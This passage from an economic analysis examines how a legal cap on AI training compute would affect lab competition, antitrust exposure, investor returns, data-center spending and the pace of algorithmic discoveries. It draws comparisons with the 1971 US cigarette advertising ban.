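| Displays, promotions, samples and similar | 69 | 161 | 422 |
| Other | 221 | 10 | 57 |
| Total | 361 | 491 | 1,242 |

Before the ban, more than half of the companies' spending went to the category that included broadcasting. By 1975 they had increased their spending on everything else from $140 million to $481 million, more than replacing what they had spent on television and radio. Consumer prices rose by about 39 percent in those five years, so the total had only just returned to its 1970 level after inflation. By 1980 the inflation-adjusted total was about 60 percent above that level.

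Spending took time to move to the other media. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) describes a sharp fall right after the ban, then a recovery that took spending past its old level within five years. Qi modeled how tobacco companies plan their advertising over time and fitted the model to industry records that lawsuits had made public. The journal version of the paper attributes 74 percent of the increase after the ban to how competition in the industry develops over time, and 26 percent to learning. Anyone who looked only at the first year or two would have concluded that the ban saved the companies money permanently. Early evidence about an AI cap could mislead in the same way, because labs might need several years to find the best substitutes for large training runs.

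Researchers disagree about whether the ban raised profits. In theory, it could have if cigarette advertising mainly took customers from other brands. Each company would then have to advertise because the others did, although they would all be better off if they all advertised less. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, which supports the idea that it mainly took customers from other brands.

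*The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) reviews mixed evidence on whether profits rose after the ban. Eckard found that industry profits rose significantly, and Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) reached a similar conclusion from investors' reactions. Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) also studied investors' reactions but found no gain in tobacco companies' stock returns.

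Iwasaki and Tremblay instead used yearly data from 1963 to 2002 on the industry's labor, capital, materials and three kinds of marketing. For each year, they estimated the cheapest combination of these inputs that could have produced the same output, and compared its cost with what the companies actually spent. The companies generally came closer to the cheapest combination under the advertising restrictions, which suggests that the ban helped them more by reducing wasteful competition than it hurt them by taking away a useful medium. This is only indirect evidence of higher profits, and it comes from one industry with a single observation per year.

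Anti-smoking messages largely disappeared from broadcasting along with cigarette advertisements in 1971, which makes the profits harder to interpret. Broadcasters that carried the advertisements had been required to give time to these messages too, usually about a third as much. Sales rose from 534 billion cigarettes in 1970 to 603 billion in 1975, so some of any increase in profits may have come from the loss of the messages rather than from companies spending less to compete.

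Motta (2011), in *Advertising bans*, argues that a ban usually lowers profits if advertising makes brands seem different from each other, because companies can charge more for a distinctive brand. In Motta's model, a ban raises profits only if the products are already very different without advertising and advertising attracts hardly any new customers to the market. Better AI models clearly seem to fail the second condition, because they bring in new customers and make new uses possible. Labs would lose those sales under a training cap, while tobacco companies had no similar loss under the advertising ban. It is less clear whether AI models meet the first condition, since customers may choose between similar models based on the apps around them.

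The effects on market shares weaken the argument that a limit helps smaller firms. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that it had reduced competition. The leading companies' combined market share became steadier or grew. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were more likely to keep buying the same brand after the ban, although they became more sensitive to price.

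A likely reason is that television had been the best way for a new brand to become known, while established brands could rely on their past advertising. Motta cites a theoretical study by Doraszelski and Markovich that reaches this conclusion. A training cap would similarly weaken a newcomer's best way to win customers, which is to offer a clearly better model. The comparison is weaker for labs that compete on price, because they could save money by building on a published model trained at the cap, and an advertising ban gives small cigarette makers no such saving.

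### Why an agreed limit raises antitrust questions

In 1969, before Congress acted, the tobacco industry offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected it from antitrust law. It needed that protection because competitors that agree to compete less may be breaking the law, even if the result is good for public health.

The first table shows why the law restricts such agreements. Both rivals are better off with a cap of 0.5 than with no cap, so they would have a reason to agree on it even if it helped no one else. Customers could end up with worse products or wait longer for better ones. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who lose money because of one can sue for three times their losses.

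The closest precedent for a limit on research comes from the car industry. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and had delayed it by waiting for common installation dates. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to solve a public problem. A company that moved first would have raised its own costs and put pressure on the others to follow. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements.

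AI labs could answer that the car makers delayed a safety technology, while the labs' agreement would delay a dangerous one. US courts may not accept that defense. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition before the Supreme Court, arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A narrower agreement, for example to share test results or use the same safety evaluations, would be much easier to defend than a limit on how much each lab may train.

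On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Under US law, similar statements or actions by competitors don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers would need evidence that the companies had committed to each other to slow down.

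Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs talk to each other about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what labs may do together. A waiver for safety talks would not necessarily cover an agreement to limit training compute, which would affect competition much more directly.

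A government-imposed cap avoids most of these problems, because the labs would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask for such a law, even if they expect to profit from it. Labs could therefore lobby together for a training cap that they couldn't legally agree on among themselves. They would still need to be careful about side agreements, such as a promise not to use the savings to hire each other's researchers.

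## How a cap changes the return to investors

A training cap would reduce investors' return from building the leading model, because customers would pay less for less capable models. But it would also raise returns by keeping each model competitive for longer, because rivals would take longer to release a better one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in mid-2025 that spending ten times as much on training might raise a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. According to him, a drug company will often say the better model is worth about ten times as much. If revenue rises that steeply with training, a cap would rule out most of the revenue investors hope for. But Amodei also said that big companies use only a little of what current models can do, so sales could keep growing even if the models stopped improving.

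### How quickly a model loses its customers

The second effect is easier to measure. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major lab. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 AI developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's parameters never change, so it can answer questions as well after a year as on its first day. If it loses customers, that is mainly because they have found something better.

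Zhang and colleagues define a frontier version as one in the top tenth for capability at its release. The typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, three quarters within twenty weeks and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share, and the lab's own newer versions took most of the rest. Price cuts on older models had almost no effect. The split between rivals and the lab's own versions is uncertain because it is based on only the 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. In most of the alternative calculations, rivals took between two thirds and nine tenths of the lost share.

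A model version can lose market share without losing much revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale earned only 8 percent less. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the drop would have been 67 to 78 percent.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, by changing a single line of code. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly. The rate varied by task even within the marketplace. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, while their share of translation didn't fall.

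### What happens if progress slows by half

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a formula:

decay = θ·(1 − s)·g

Here g is the rate at which rivals' models improve, θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, and s is the version's own market share, which is usually small enough to ignore. Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and the frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year. θ is estimated at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than another makes about fifteen times as many sales at the same price.

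Together these numbers give a decay of 2.78 log points a year. Log points measure proportional change, so a loss of 1 log point leaves 37 percent of the original share and a loss of 2 leaves 14 percent. A separate calculation without the formula gave a loss to competing models of 2.56 log points. The formula was also about right on average across twelve kinds of use, although it wrongly predicted a decline in translation.

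The study's central estimate of the actual decay is 3.2 log points a year, which leaves a version with 4 percent of its share after a year. If a cap halved the rate at which rivals improved, the formula implies that decay would fall to 1.6 log points a year, and the version would keep 20 percent.

Slower decay makes a version more valuable for a given income at launch. If that income shrinks at rate δ and investors require interest at rate r, the version is worth

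launch income / (r + δ)

With annual interest of 10 percent and annual decay of 3.2, a version's lifetime income is worth about 3.6 months of launch income today, so the version has to earn its value very quickly. With decay of 1.6, it is worth about 7.1 months, and investors would have roughly twice as long to get their money back.

This gain could disappear if the cap also slowed the growth of the market. When the market grows at rate m, the denominator becomes r + δ − m. Anthropic's revenue has been growing by about 1.5 log points a year, or 4.5-fold. At that growth rate and today's decay rate, a version is worth 6.7 months of launch income. If a cap halved the decay rate but stopped the market growing, a version would be worth 7.1 months. If it halved both the decay rate and the growth rate, a version would be worth 12.6 months.

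Launch income would probably be lower too, because each new version would be a smaller improvement and win less of the market. At the same price, a version half a standard deviation better than a rival's sells about 3.9 times as much as the rival's, but a version with half that lead would sell only twice as much.

Slower decay in each version's revenue also doesn't bring more money into the industry as a whole. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year and labs release 20 versions a year. In a steady market, each version earns $3 billion on average, whether over three months or two years. Investors as a group gain only if labs release fewer versions or spend less on each one.

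Under a cap, labs might well release fewer versions. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a lab waits to release a new version until it improves enough on the last one to justify the fixed cost of a launch, such as safety tests. If AI models improved half as fast and the lab still wanted the same improvement, it would wait twice as long.

The decay in each lab's share might slow by less than half at first, because a cap slows only the labs that have reached it. If all the proprietary labs stopped improving while open-weight models kept advancing at today's pace, each lab would still lose about 41 percent of its share in a year. Under a fixed cap, these losses would continue until the open-weight models caught up.

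A lab also owns assets that outlast any one model version, including its data and research methods. When a release puts a lab ahead of its rivals, between half and three fifths of that lead remains a year later. Much of what investors pay for is the lab's ability to build the next model. A cap wouldn't destroy that ability, but it would limit which models the lab could build with it.

### Do labs invest too much or too little?

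A cap could raise profits and still be bad for customers. When a lab improves its model, some of its extra profit comes at the expense of rivals, which gives labs a reason to invest too much. But customers usually pay less for the improvement than it is worth to them, and the lab doesn't receive the difference, which gives it a reason to invest too little.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs invest too little. They estimate that the profit a lab takes from rivals is about 74 percent of the benefit that customers get without paying for it. The ratio is

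(1 − s0 − s) / (1 − s)

where s is each lab's share of the market and s0 is the share of outside alternatives, such as open-weight models sold at cost. They use three equal labs with 27 percent each and alternatives with 19 percent. The ratio is below one because some customers switch from the alternatives, and no lab loses profit when they do. The all-pay auction seems to suggest the opposite, that much of the spending is wasteful, but it leaves out the benefit to customers.

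The result assumes that labs set prices to maximize their own profit, taking rivals' prices as given, and that rivals don't change their research plans in response to a better model. It also assumes that a model that gains customers takes them from all the others in proportion to their market shares. The study's estimate of buyers' sensitivity to price is imprecise, but the ratio stays below one across different estimates, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89. Investment was also too low in a simulation where labs do react to each other's releases.

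The calculation counts only profits, customers' gains and the cost of compute. People who want a cap because they think advanced AI is dangerous would also count the harm it might do to everyone else, which could reverse the result. But by the study's measure, a cap that reduced investment would make an existing shortfall worse.

### Do individual models pay for themselves?

Amodei argues that an AI company can lose more money each year even if every model it builds is profitable. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. Its annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then $8 billion, although each of the first two models earns twice what it cost to train.

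If the example is realistic, a cap would make such a company profitable almost immediately. With a limit of $1 billion on the 2025 training run, it would make $1 billion that year instead of losing $8 billion. Amodei expects something similar even without a law. He said that once models can't get any larger, the company becomes a large and very profitable business. If models instead stop getting better, it loses what it spent on the last one and returns to its earlier size. The numbers in the example are invented, and he declined to make specific claims about how quickly real models earn back their cost.

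Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion in revenue from all its products in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. The compute to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and other running costs used up roughly all of that. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 doesn't seem to have paid for itself.

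At a gross profit of $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion, before counting salaries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. If a cap had doubled GPT-5's time as the leading model, its gross profit would have reached $4 billion, still less than the cost of development. The cap would also have saved OpenAI only a few hundred million dollars on final training runs, if these took the same small share of its research compute as in 2024.

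However, there is no clear way to decide which research to count as part of GPT-5's cost. Some of the $5 billion will also help OpenAI build later models, and some of the work behind GPT-5 was done earlier. Profit margins may also have risen since 2025. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on Claude Opus 4.7 is over 70 percent, compared with about 30 percent for OpenAI's products in the GPT-5 period. At a 70 percent margin, GPT-5's gross profit would have been $4.2 billion.

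The cost of the training run alone is much easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60 percent margin, a version recovers its development cost if its annual rate of sales about a month after launch is 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. A $500 million run would need annual sales of $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, while the $25 million run allowed by a cap of 10^25 FLOP would need only $65 million to $78 million. A small lab that could avoid most other research costs by copying published methods might therefore become profitable with few customers.

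Investors in the leading labs have accepted losses for a different reason. Sevilla and colleagues compare them to the early investors in Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually, and some investors hope that AI will eventually do most of the work people are now paid for. A cap low enough to prevent AI from doing that work would remove the main reason to accept the losses. Labs could still earn more from advertising, cheaper inference and new users, but those gains would probably justify much less investment.

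### Profits when rivals can match the product

A capped lab might save billions of dollars on training and still earn less, because more competitors could offer an equally good model. Zhang and colleagues' pricing formula gives a sense of how much less. A lab's gross margin is

1 / (λ·(1 − S))

where S is the lab's market share and λ is buyers' sensitivity to price. The table starts with their three equal labs and a λ of 1.87, the value that matches the 73 percent median margin they observed. It then supposes that a cap lets ten equal labs share the same sales. Profits are gross profits as a percentage of everything customers spend.

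| Market | Gross margin | Profit of each lab | Profit of all labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 73% | 20% | 59% |
| Ten labs | 58% | 4.7% | 47% |
| Ten labs, buyers twice as sensitive to price | 29% | 2.4% | 24% |

When the number of labs rises from three to ten, each original lab loses about three quarters of its profit, but the industry's total profit falls by only a fifth. Most of the profit the original labs lose goes to investors in the new labs. The total falls much further if buyers see the models as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. A cap could lead buyers to do this by making it harder to build a clearly better model.

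Other companies can also run open-weight models and charge for them, and prices for the same model can vary widely. The developer's own price is typically about 3.7 times that of the cheapest other host, which is where the 73 percent margin comes from. But the implied margin was 83 percent for Alibaba, 19 percent for Moonshot, 10 percent for DeepSeek and zero for Cohere. These are list prices, so they don't show how many customers pay them.

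*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that if models stop improving, profits will depend on how hard it is for companies to switch suppliers. Connecting a model to a company's systems can take months, and contracts often last years. In the paper's most likely scenario, today's leaders keep their customers for this reason even after better alternatives appear. The paper assumed that capabilities were already leveling off. Later models have disproved this, but a binding cap could create similar conditions by law.

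On OpenRouter, by contrast, customers complete half of their adjustment to a new model in about five and a half weeks. If most businesses behaved like them, a cap would give rivals a real chance to win customers, which would reduce profits for the leaders' investors. But if switching suppliers is as hard as *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* suggests, the leaders would keep their customers and the money they saved on training.

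### How much data center spending depends on larger models

Zhang and colleagues report that the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers and chips, and cite forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. If five leading labs each spent as much on final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, their combined spending would be less than 1 percent of either sum.

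The best available breakdown of one lab's compute is for OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues put inference at about 40 percent of its total in 2025. Other reported figures suggest nearly half, since OpenAI spent roughly $8.8 billion on inference and expected to spend $9 billion on compute for research and development. A training cap would directly restrict only the final training runs. If these took a tenth of the research compute, as in 2024, they used 5 or 6 percent of OpenAI's total.

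OpenAI has already increased its spending on compute while shrinking its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller because OpenAI got better results by spending more on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to nearly double from 2024 to 2025. However, OpenAI could expect to train larger models again later, which a permanent cap would rule out.

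The indirect effect of a cap could be much larger. Companies build data centers years ahead for customers they don't yet have, and they expect better models to attract many of those customers. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry's annual revenue in 2030 will be $800 billion less than it needs to pay for its investments. If a cap lowered expected sales, companies would have to build less or accept a bigger shortfall.

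A lab can also fail by buying too much compute before the revenue arrives. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei defended Anthropic's relatively cautious spending plans by saying that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. An unexpected cap could cause such a miscalculation, so labs might cut chip orders once lawmakers seriously considered a cap, well before it took effect.

Chips lose value quickly, which makes overbuilding more expensive. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* puts their useful life at one to three years, although the large technology companies spread the cost over five or six. The shorter estimate is open to dispute because the evidence on physical wear comes partly from one unnamed Google engineer. If that estimate is roughly right, unused chips would become outdated before demand recovered and would be of limited help to small labs. After the telecom crash of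 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment cheaply, but surplus AI chips might stay useful for only a year or two.

Any fall in construction would take time to appear. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reported that about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027 in the top 20 US states was under construction by November 2026. Most of the 62.2 gigawatts it forecast the country would add in 2028 was not yet under construction. A new restriction would therefore affect spending in 2028 much more than in 2027, unless it stopped work that had already begun.

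### How investors have reacted to possible limits

Share prices are a faster but less reliable measure of what investors expect. The closest test of a limit on AI development came on September 14, 2026, after several AI executives called for a slowdown. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Chip companies fell further, with Nvidia down 3.3 percent, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) down 4 percent, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk each down about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

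Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose on the same day. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the difference to chip makers needing AI spending to continue, whereas these companies might profit from spending less. That fits the idea that a limit can raise profits by letting companies spend less on competing with each other. This split is better evidence than a fall in the whole market, because a general problem such as higher interest rates would normally have hurt both groups. But it covers only one day of trading, and it followed a call for a slowdown rather than a law.

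A much larger fall followed the US midterm elections of November 3, in which the Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction. On November 5 the Nasdaq lost 5.5 percent. AMD fell 17 percent, Nvidia 9 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 10 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2 percent. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

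It is hard to blame the election alone for the fall, because the Dow Jones index had risen 3 percent the day before, when investors already knew who had won. That was its best performance after a midterm in 44 years. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, points out that some companies fell immediately. The power company Vistra lost 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, lost 13 percent, while some of the largest technology companies gained. Investors may have needed a day to work out the consequences for other companies.

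In between, Asian markets fell overnight, oil prices rebounded, and the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm dropped after weak earnings. Investors were already worried about higher interest rates, heavy borrowing and whether AI spending would pay off, according to The Straits Times. The Nasdaq had already fallen sharply several times since mid-October. With investors this nervous, the market could have dropped sharply after fairly minor political news.

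Even if fear of restrictions caused the whole fall, the price change wouldn't show how much damage investors expected from them. A stock falls 5 percent if the chance of a law that would halve its value rises by 10 percentage points, or if the chance of a law that would cut its value by a tenth rises by 50 points. Nobody observes these probabilities directly. The election also raised the prospect of limits on building data centers, which resemble a hardware cap, so the reaction is weak evidence about a cap on training.

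Investors can keep putting money into AI even when share prices fall. Some analysts wondered whether the sell-off would delay Anthropic's stock market listing, but the company sold about $81 billion of shares two weeks later, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bill was still before Congress at the time.

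## Where research money goes when large training runs are barred

The leading labs spend only a small part of their compute bill on final training runs, so whether a training cap slows AI research depends mostly on what labs can achieve without larger runs.

### How much money a cap would free

The "training" figure in a company's accounts can be misleading. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 compute bill at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Only about $500 million of this paid for final runs of released models. The share of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development (R&D) fell to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

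Anthropic uses more of its compute for R&D than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses 30 percent of it to serve customers, close to Anthropic's latest figure. Suppose also that under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the lab still trains four models a year at the limit, for $25 million each. The table shows results for two shares of R&D compute spent on final runs, OpenAI's (about 10 percent) and MiniMax's (about 23 percent). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

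| | Final runs take 10% of R&D compute | Final runs take 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Final training runs | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Experiments, data and unreleased models | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Money freed by the cap | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Possible increase in experiments and data | 10% | 28% |

The cap frees 6 to 15 percent of the lab's compute bill. The share could be higher because trial runs and unreleased models can also exceed the limit. If a fifth of the $6.3 billion in the first column paid for runs above the limit, the cap would free up to another $1.3 billion.

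Money moved from final training runs to experiments would also buy less computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. If a dollar spent on experiments buys half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, then final runs that take 10 percent of the money perform 18 percent of the operations.

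### Data, further training and AI researchers

A capped lab would look for improvements that don't add to the operations the law counts, such as better training data. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore use about 3.4×10^24 FLOP to generate 17 trillion tokens, enough for a training run at the cap. A lab could generate ten times as much text and train only on the best tenth. That would cost at least $85 million, and probably several times more because generating text uses chips inefficiently. Under a rule like the EU's, which counts the generation of artificial training data, the lab would be far over a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

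The possible gain from better training data is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a large comparison of text collections whose creators claimed that their own best collection made training ten times as efficient. But most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency.

Further training has substantially improved existing models. The same paper cites an estimate that teaching models to reason at length before answering was worth as much as ten times more pre-training, though the resulting models cost more to run. If a cap counts every stage of training, a lab that already trains at the limit can add reinforcement learning only by cutting pre-training. It could still train separate models for law, biology and programming, each at the limit. The $600 million in the first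 column would pay for 24 such models.

Labs can also use freed chips to run AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that need a person. A training cap would probably hold back the second effect more, since a lab could still reduce the compute its models need to run but would find it harder to make them able to do new tasks. In the paper's model, the tasks are complements, meaning plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A lab that kept adding AI researchers would therefore gain less and less from them if the tasks left to people took as long as before.

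### Could a ban speed up general AI?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that people who fear advanced AI should at least consider trying to slow it down. A reader commented with a weak guess that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would instead bring general AI (roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can) slightly closer, because attention would move from larger runs to new algorithms. At the chip prices used above, $10 million buys about 4×10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than Kimi K2.5 took to train.

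For labs that keep improving the current kind of model, the guess looks too strong. A leading lab's effective compute grows through better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses yearly gains of 2.8-fold from methods and 1.4-fold from hardware. If the budget for the largest run also doubles each year, effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. Under a fixed cap on operations, only the gain from methods remains, so to keep up the old pace researchers would have to improve methods as much in one year as they now do in two. An extra 10 to 28 percent for experiments and data is unlikely to achieve that.

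The guess is more plausible if general AI needs a different approach from today's language models. The labs may then be spending most of their money and talent on a dead end, and a cap could push them to look for other approaches while they still have plenty of both. Some people who think language models won't lead to general AI worry about compute limits for this reason.

An early reply to the original comment was that a ban would make little difference either way, because most research groups already had enough compute to find new algorithms, and few had so much that it distracted them, except perhaps at the largest companies. Another reply is that the success of language models has drawn so much money into AI that even neglected approaches may get more than they otherwise would. A ban could also scare investors away from the whole field, since a government that bars large language models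 might bar whatever replaces them. Most alternatives would also run on the same chips, so a hardware cap would slow them too.

None of this settles whether a neglected approach exists. There is better evidence on how much compute it takes to discover new methods.

### What it costs to discover a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations that were used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models those two built on. The innovations include new model designs, ways of preparing text, and ways of splitting work among many chips.

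For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That much computation would cost about $100 today. The most expensive innovation, a method for predicting several tokens at once, took 3.85×10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million.

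Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation by this measure. Most of these do the same calculations faster, so researchers can check that the answers are right without training a whole model. But some need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

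Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

These limits are much stricter than the training caps in current proposals. Barnett's first kind of limit applies to all the operations a developer uses in a given period, including every experiment, rather than to each run separately. The table, calculated from Barnett's list, shows how many innovations fit under different limits on total operations. The middle column assumes that, counting failed experiments, each innovation took ten times as many operations as published.

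| Limit on total FLOP per innovation | All 36, as published | All 36, at ten times the cost | The eight from 2024, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 18 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 24 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 29 | 8 |

Every innovation took less than 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, so the treaty would not have stopped the original research. The Sanders and Casar bill, with its limit of 10^25 FLOP, would not have stopped it even if each innovation had taken ten times the published compute.

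The last column is less reassuring for researchers on small budgets. The innovations that fit under the lowest limit all date from before 2024. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median innovation will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. The result for eight H100s is also weak evidence about recent work, because Barnett had hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none from 2024.

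The most serious gap in the data is failed experiments, which papers rarely report and nobody outside the labs can count. The tenfold figure in the table is only an illustration. The catalogue also leaves out later tests at larger scale, the earlier research an innovation built on, and private methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also look for different methods that need little compute to test and are most useful for smaller models.

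A small lab could have afforded the chips for many of these innovations, but it would also have needed people with the right ideas. Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to companies and seven to universities.

### Open research on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, uses eight H100s, the same number as Barnett's limit. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as they can, and publish their code for others to build on. The starting point was a version of the smallest GPT-2 model that took 45 minutes to train. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, and it has fallen further since. Renting the chips for a three-minute run costs about a dollar.

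One method from the contest, Muon, is now used to train large models. Jordan and others developed it to adjust a model's parameters during training, and used it to set several records. Moonshot later reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard method. It used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, builds on that model. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5.

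A small group can therefore find a valuable method under a very strict hardware limit. But Moonshot had to modify Muon before it worked reliably at large scale, and discovering this took far more than eight chips. Many of the contest's other tricks may help only small models. Some of the speedup comes from using the chips better rather than needing fewer operations, and the tricks behind that part would be less valuable under a cap on operations.

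### Methods that pay only at large scale

A discovery that is cheap to make can still need a large training run to be worth much. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines the sources of that gain.

Gundlach and colleagues first replaced the modern parts of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some improvements overlap. Adding estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs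 that use only part of a model at a time raised the total to about 76. The gain they wanted to explain was still nearly 300 times as large.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a fairly high level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer.

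Another 3.7-fold gain came from Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The remaining improvements, which help about equally at any scale, contributed 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. The two gains that grow with scale account for 88 percent of that total when measured in logarithms, which allow the separate gains to be added. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

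The large numbers are extrapolated from experiments whose biggest model had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than Kimi K2. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM, a design that few people have tried to scale up. But when they raised or lowered the difference between the two trends by a quarter, the scale-dependent methods still accounted for most of the gain.

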